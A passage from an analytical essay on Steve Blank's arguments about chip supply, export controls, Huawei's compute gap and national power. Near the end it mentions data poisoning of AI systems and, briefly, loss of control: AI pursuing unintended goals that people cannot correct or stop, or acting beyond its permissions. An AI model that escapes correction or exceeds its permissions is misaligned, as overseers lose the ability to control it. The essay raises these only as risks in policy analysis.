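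Intel's Ohio site shows how slow the results can be. Intel first planned to start production there in 2025, but in February of that year it moved the date to 2030 or 2031. Mills reports that the $28 billion project received its first CHIPS Act payment, $1.5 billion, in May 2026, after Intel finished the basement level of the first fab. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran short of capacity. This seems to strengthen Blank's case for patient capital, because a company that cuts construction in a bad year can't quickly build a fab when demand returns.

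In August 2025 Intel also announced an agreement that gave the US government about 10% of the company in return for money the government had already awarded but not yet paid, including $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants. It is unclear how the Ohio payment in 2026 fits with this deal. Taxpayers can now profit if Intel recovers, which an ordinary grant would not allow. They can also lose money, and officials may find it harder to treat Intel's competitors fairly.

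Blank's first objection to government investing applies here too, because he thought agencies were poorly equipped to make judgements like which chip company to own. Yu (2026) reports in *US backing grows, but Intel insists turnaround remains independently run* that Intel maintains it still runs its own recovery. Yu also describes a conflict for any government-backed foundry, which needs years of heavy investment but also has to respond quickly to customers and new technology.

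*US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes another shift in Washington's priorities by September 2026, from subsidising foundries to supporting a broad range of technologies for AI computing. This goes beyond fabs, as Blank wanted, but the strategy is still for AI rather than all the fields he listed.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

The October 2022 controls went much further than the earlier restrictions on Huawei. American companies needed a licence to sell equipment to Chinese fabs making logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below, or advanced memory chips. The rules also restricted Americans' work at those fabs, so Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of China. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that US officials wanted to cut off China's access to chips that support its military modernisation and surveillance. The controls therefore addressed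 the first two problems from Blank's class, but not the third.

The United States imposed its export controls without Japan or the Netherlands, which left a large gap. Chinese fabs could replace some American machines with similar ones from Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the Dutch company ASML could still sell them lithography machines older than its EUV models. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, after negotiations with Washington.

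*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares these talks with the Cold War, when the United States and its allies agreed through a committee called CoCom on which exports to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The paper notes that many officials and observers were optimistic about the new effort. The allies have more to lose this time because China, unlike the Soviet Union, is one of the biggest customers for their machines.

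Washington widened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. In ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, the policy analyst Greg Allen called the December 2024 controls stronger than the 2023 rules but said major gaps remained. The delay before their release had also given Chinese companies time to stockpile. The second Trump administration appears to have kept and expanded the controls.

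The export controls had early effects, but these are difficult to measure. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* reports that China's chip output fell by 17% in the first two months of 2023 compared with a year earlier. Demand for chips was weak worldwide at the time, so the controls probably caused only part of the drop. Steinfeld concludes that the controls have had a significant effect on China's chip industry.

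Export controls may also speed up the competition they are meant to prevent. A 2022 commentary in *Fortune* argued that bans were unlikely to stop advanced technology from spreading. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the controls limited China's access to equipment for next-generation chips, but China responded by investing more in its own industry. American companies also lost sales in China, which leaves them less to spend on research. If this continues for long enough, the controls could weaken the US lead they were meant to protect.

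However, China wanted its own chip industry before the export controls. In his 2021 notes, Blank described a national plan to meet China's demand for chips by 2030 and wrote that more than half of the 29 fabs starting construction in 2021 and 2022 were in China and Taiwan. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from local suppliers, but Beijing was going to support those suppliers anyway. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the controls delay China more than the extra investment speeds it up.

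A delay could still matter militarily. In an interview posted by Tufts University, an analyst says that lacking any single type of chip would not halt China's military modernisation, because engineers can design around it. But worse chips force them to give up some performance, reliability or power efficiency. On this view, the controls can make Chinese weapons less capable without stopping China from building them.

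China can also retaliate without targeting TSMC. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports that Beijing answered the American controls with broad restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which many industries need. Subsidies for American fabs give little protection against this, because fabs in the United States need imported materials too.

Blank seems to favour equipment controls. In his 2022 essay, he counts the early restrictions among the "cracks" in China's progress, though he doesn't discuss whether allies would join them. His link to Applied Materials is no reason to suspect bias here, because the company loses Chinese sales when the US tightens the controls.

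### Blank's criticism of the science cuts

New fabs need engineers, and the January 2026 lecture notes list too little workforce training as one weakness of the CHIPS and Science Act. Research grants help train those engineers. The Act authorised more money for government science agencies, but Congress has to approve that money each year. In 2025 the Trump administration instead cut research grants and staff.

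Blank criticised the cuts in *How the United States Gave Up Being a Science Superpower*. His main example is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which tried to limit what it pays universities for indirect costs, such as laboratory space, data storage and safety compliance. Universities had typically received about $50 for indirect costs on top of every $100 of direct research spending, and the NIH wanted to pay $15. The policy was being fought over in court when Blank wrote.

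Blank argues that universities would respond by cutting laboratories and student places, and that scientists would leave for countries that recruit them, including China. American universities produce more than 1,100 science-based start-ups a year, so he also expects fewer new companies. He cites Britain as a warning, because it led many scientific fields before the Second World War. It ran its wartime research mainly through government laboratories, while the United States paid universities to do much of its own, and Britain never regained its lead.

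Britain's near-bankruptcy after the war, which Blank acknowledges, weakens the comparison, because Britain might have fallen behind even with the American system. He also blames Britain's nationalisation of key industries for reducing competition. A similar criticism could be made of the US government's new stake in Intel, although 10% is far short of nationalisation.

Blank praised a decentralised system in his 2025 article and called for a national strategy in his 2022 essay, but the two positions are compatible. In both pieces, he wants the government to provide much of the money and people outside government, either professors or investors, to choose the projects. The NIH funds medical research, so cuts there would affect the chip industry only indirectly. Lasting cuts at the National Science Foundation, which funds engineering and computer science, would do more damage to the supply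 of people who can design chips and run fabs.

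## Why Blank ties AI and military power to chip supply

Blank connected his work on chips to AI in May 2022, four months after he published his map of the industry. In an explainer on AI and machine learning, he argues that AI will transform business and war, and that nobody can build the most advanced AI systems without the newest AI chips. Foundries such as TSMC make nearly all of those chips, so a country that lost access to TSMC could also fall behind in AI.

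### From neural networks to foundries

In machine learning, a computer derives rules from examples instead of following rules written by people. Blank concentrates on neural networks, which contain large numbers of adjustable values called weights. During training, the network classifies an example, such as a picture of a cat, and the training program compares the result with the correct answer. The program then works backwards through the network and adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. After training, the network can make predictions about new data, a process engineers call inference.

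Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which is multiplying and adding the numbers in large grids. Many of the calculations don't depend on each other, so a chip can do them at the same time. An ordinary processor does most of its work one step at a time, while a GPU has hundreds or thousands of cores that work in parallel. AI chips also move data to and from memory faster. Blank writes that they are tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than ordinary processors at this work.

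He then argues that the chips also have to be new. Older AI chips use so much energy, he writes, that overall costs and delays are at least ten times greater, which makes cutting-edge AI "virtually impossible" without the latest ones. This passage closely follows *AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Khan and Mann, who also worked on the Georgetown supply-chain study, and the tenfold estimate is theirs. Blank doesn't say how old an "older" chip is, which matters because a chip one generation behind adds much less to the cost than one that is ten years old.

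Blank says AI chip designers all leave the last step, manufacturing, to foundries such as TSMC. Intel, which he names in the same passage as a supplier of AI chips, is an exception.

Memory makers, like foundries, could hold up the supply of AI chips. Blank says that fast memory is one reason these chips perform well, but he doesn't connect that point to the companies that make the memory. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, considers this memory the key bottleneck in production at Huawei, which now designs China's leading AI chips. Blank does point out that software is another obstacle for rival chipmakers. Popular AI programs run on Nvidia's CUDA platform, so a rival has to build its own compilers and other tools before customers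 can switch.

### The GPT-3 example

Blank uses GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in 2020, to show how much computing power AI needs. He writes that training it takes 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips more than a month, and that the cluster cost about $25 million, or about $24,400 a chip.

The example is probably an estimate of what the training would need on A100s. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the older V100 and introduced it in May 2020, the month Nvidia launched the A100. The $25 million is also the price of the machines, which their owner can reuse for other models. If the cluster lasted four years, one month would account for about $500,000 of the price, before electricity and staff. Many companies could have afforded that in 2022.

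The growth in spending since then supports Blank's argument better than his example does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of one Chinese data centre at $6.4 billion in November 2026, more than 250 times the price of the GPT-3 cluster.

### From AI to national power

Blank's classes treat national power as more than armed force. In *Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition*, he lists its elements as diplomacy, information, military capabilities, economic strength, finance, intelligence and law enforcement. On this view, a chip shortage can weaken a country even if its weapons still work. One team in the 2021 class began with US dependence on TSMC and ended by asking how the government could train more semiconductor workers.

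In his AI explainer, Blank expects governments to combine travel records, camera footage and phone signals to track people automatically, which he says has already made traditional spying untenable in most cities. He expects AI to find targets in satellite images, coordinate drone swarms, and sort and translate more intercepted material than human analysts could read. Malware could probe a network and adapt to its defences, while defenders could use AI to find the weak points first. He describes a future battlefield where AI predicts the enemy's next move and recommends a response, then sends the orders to the weapons once a person agrees.

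Yet Blank writes that the main obstacle to innovation in national security is culture rather than technology. He says the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies avoid risk and stick to familiar methods. In one thought experiment, he imagines a visitor from the future persuading a company and a government in 1950 to adopt computers. Both beat their rivals by using computers sooner, regardless of who built the machines.

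This weakens any claim that chips alone decide the outcome. The United States could have the best chips and still lose ground to a country that put weaker ones to use faster. Chip supply still matters, because a military that overcame its resistance to AI would need more chips. Supply is the more urgent problem for a country short of chips, but the United States has plenty, so its more urgent problem is culture.

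Many of the weapons Blank describes could work without leading-edge chips. He notes that inference needs much less compute than training, and he lists low-power chips that run trained models inside cameras, vehicles and sensors. He warns that terrorists could combine open-source AI with commercial drones to make cheap smart weapons. Newer chips matter more for training a large model or searching a huge archive of intercepted messages, because they save so much time and electricity. A military without newer chips could still field drones that recognise targets, but it would have to borrow trained models or pay more to train its own. Blank says that China gets its defence chips from SMIC, a Chinese foundry, so losing TSMC might hurt China's AI companies more than its weapons makers.

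### Do chip limits hold back China's AI?

If Blank is right, US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment should hurt China's AI. They have certainly hurt Chinese chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's six million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two gaps gives Huawei roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure, 4% of Nvidia's output, even assuming that Huawei makes two million chips.

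Both analyses trace the difference in quality to SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips but cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. The size of the difference depends on the measure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate Huawei's older 910C at 0.76 of an Nvidia H100 and Nvidia's B300 at 2.5 H100s, only about a threefold gap.

Their main subject is a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, used it to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but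 even the top of the range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2.

One site can't represent the whole country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, based on chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. A second estimate, based on how much work Chinese AI companies need to do, comes to 2.8 million. It only weakly confirms the first, because its author knew the earlier result and admits to a good deal of guesswork.

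Much of this compute is outside China. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese access to foreign cloud services at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026. Chinese companies could use these services to rent chips that they could not import.

The dispute over the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, shows that Beijing also limits imports. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arranged for the chips to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), opponents wanted to keep Chinese labs short of compute, while Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*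 that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had US permission to buy up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing apparently wanted its companies to have the compute without making Chinese data centres dependent on Nvidia.

In November 2026, both routes narrowed within days. Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s to China, even though Washington had approved the sales (Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also issued a rule on remote access, which it says should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

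According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide this compute have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many US-owned customers.

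The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer could use about 760 of them before the rule applied. That many chips would have more than twice the capacity of Blank's GPT-3 cluster, but would be a very small cluster by 2026 standards.

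| | Approximate H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Blank's GPT-3 cluster | 320 | Calculated from Nvidia's chip speeds |
| Threshold in the remote-access rule | 760 | Calculated from Nvidia's chip speeds |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | Cottier and Bye |
| Chinese access to foreign clouds, 2026 | 1 million | ServerNews |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | Cottier and Bye |
| China's total compute | 2.7 million | ChinaTalk |

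The case against Blank is that Chinese companies have built strong models anyway. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. It considers whether skilled researchers and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) can make up for such a gap. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that a chip shortage probably encouraged many of the innovations in China's openly released models. Blank acknowledged in 2022 that better algorithms had improved AI, but thought most of the gains came from more compute.

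Chinese chips are also doing more of the work. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed training of its next model. By September 2026 DeepSeek reportedly planned to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, 2026). If each chip has half the performance of an H100, the site would have about as much compute as Horinger has now.

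Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by linking more of them together. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fastest links connect 72 chips in one rack. These systems need a lot of power, but *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of China's electricity supply that could help narrow the gap. Cheap power weakens Blank's argument that energy costs make older chips unaffordable, but it doesn't help Huawei with the harder problem of making more chips.

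Chinese companies' reliance on foreign chips weakens their models' success as evidence against Blank. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) attributes that success to smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models. Chinese companies got close to the frontier with less compute than their American rivals, but they still depended on foreign chips, either directly or through the models they copied. Parekh writes that Washington and the American AI companies moved against all three sources in November, and he puts the US lead at nine months, up from three to six months. A nine-month lead would support Blank's view that chips matter, but advanced AI would still be far from "virtually impossible" for China.

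### The AI risks Blank covers

Blank writes mostly about what people might do with AI. He warns of governments that use it to watch and repress their populations, as China has done to the Uyghurs, and of fake videos, tailored disinformation and cyberattacks. He also covers ways AI can fail. An enemy could poison the training data or fool a system into missing a threat, and it is hard to explain how a neural network reaches its answers.

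Blank doesn't discuss loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that was pursuing goals they didn't intend. In 2022 he wrote that AI couldn't choose its own goals, which may be why he didn't raise it. In his battlefield example, a person approves each response, but he doesn't ask how carefully anyone could check a recommendation during a fast-moving attack. He warns that late adopters fall behind but doesn't weigh the danger of adopting AI too quickly.

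His 2026 course notes for start-up founders come somewhat closer. He tells students to ask which actions a customer will let an AI system take, how reliable the system must be and whether people can reverse its mistakes. He considers human intervention especially important for high-stakes actions. This is sensible advice for selling a product, but it assumes the system will stay within its permissions.

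### Europe's dependence on American technology

In late 2026, Blank applied the argument about dependence to the United States in *Elon Musk Just Gave Europe a Reason to Replace American Technology*. The article responds to reports of restrictions on Ukraine's use of Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. Blank had once dismissed European fears of an American "kill switch" as paranoid, but he now thinks that allies will look for other suppliers and that American companies could lose tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in sales.

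It is still unclear who was responsible. Blank relies on a Wall Street Journal report that Elon Musk personally ordered the restrictions, and CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* gives a similar account. SpaceX denied changing Ukraine's access, and Musk insists the US government controls Starshield, according to Cook (2026) in *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*. Blank says the motive hardly matters to Europeans, who will worry about losing access either way.

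He also writes that the idea of American companies cutting off Europe's AI was laughable until that week. But Encompass' *Europe's tech sovereignty package is about reducing risk not building strength* reports that Washington had already stopped Anthropic from giving foreign users its most advanced models by the summer. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, describes the shutoff as brief but says it increased Europe's desire for its own AI. The earlier case strengthens Blank's argument because it involved AI itself and the government imposed it.

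Blank is more hopeful about Europe's ability to replace American software than he was about America's ability to replace TSMC. He argues that AI has made it much cheaper to recreate products such as Microsoft Office, but not to recreate cheap access to space. But the best AI models for writing that software are American, and European companies would need chips from Nvidia and TSMC to train their own. Blank doesn't mention chips in the post, though his 2022 explainer implies that they would limit Europe's independence.

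Others expect the dependence to last. Besch and Varma, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think Europe has few alternatives for the foreseeable future and that technology may become Washington's greatest source of leverage over it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* warns that technological independence could cost Europe more than €4 trillion, and that most of the practical short-term substitutes are Chinese. It also points out that American AI chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and German lasers, which gives Europe some leverage.
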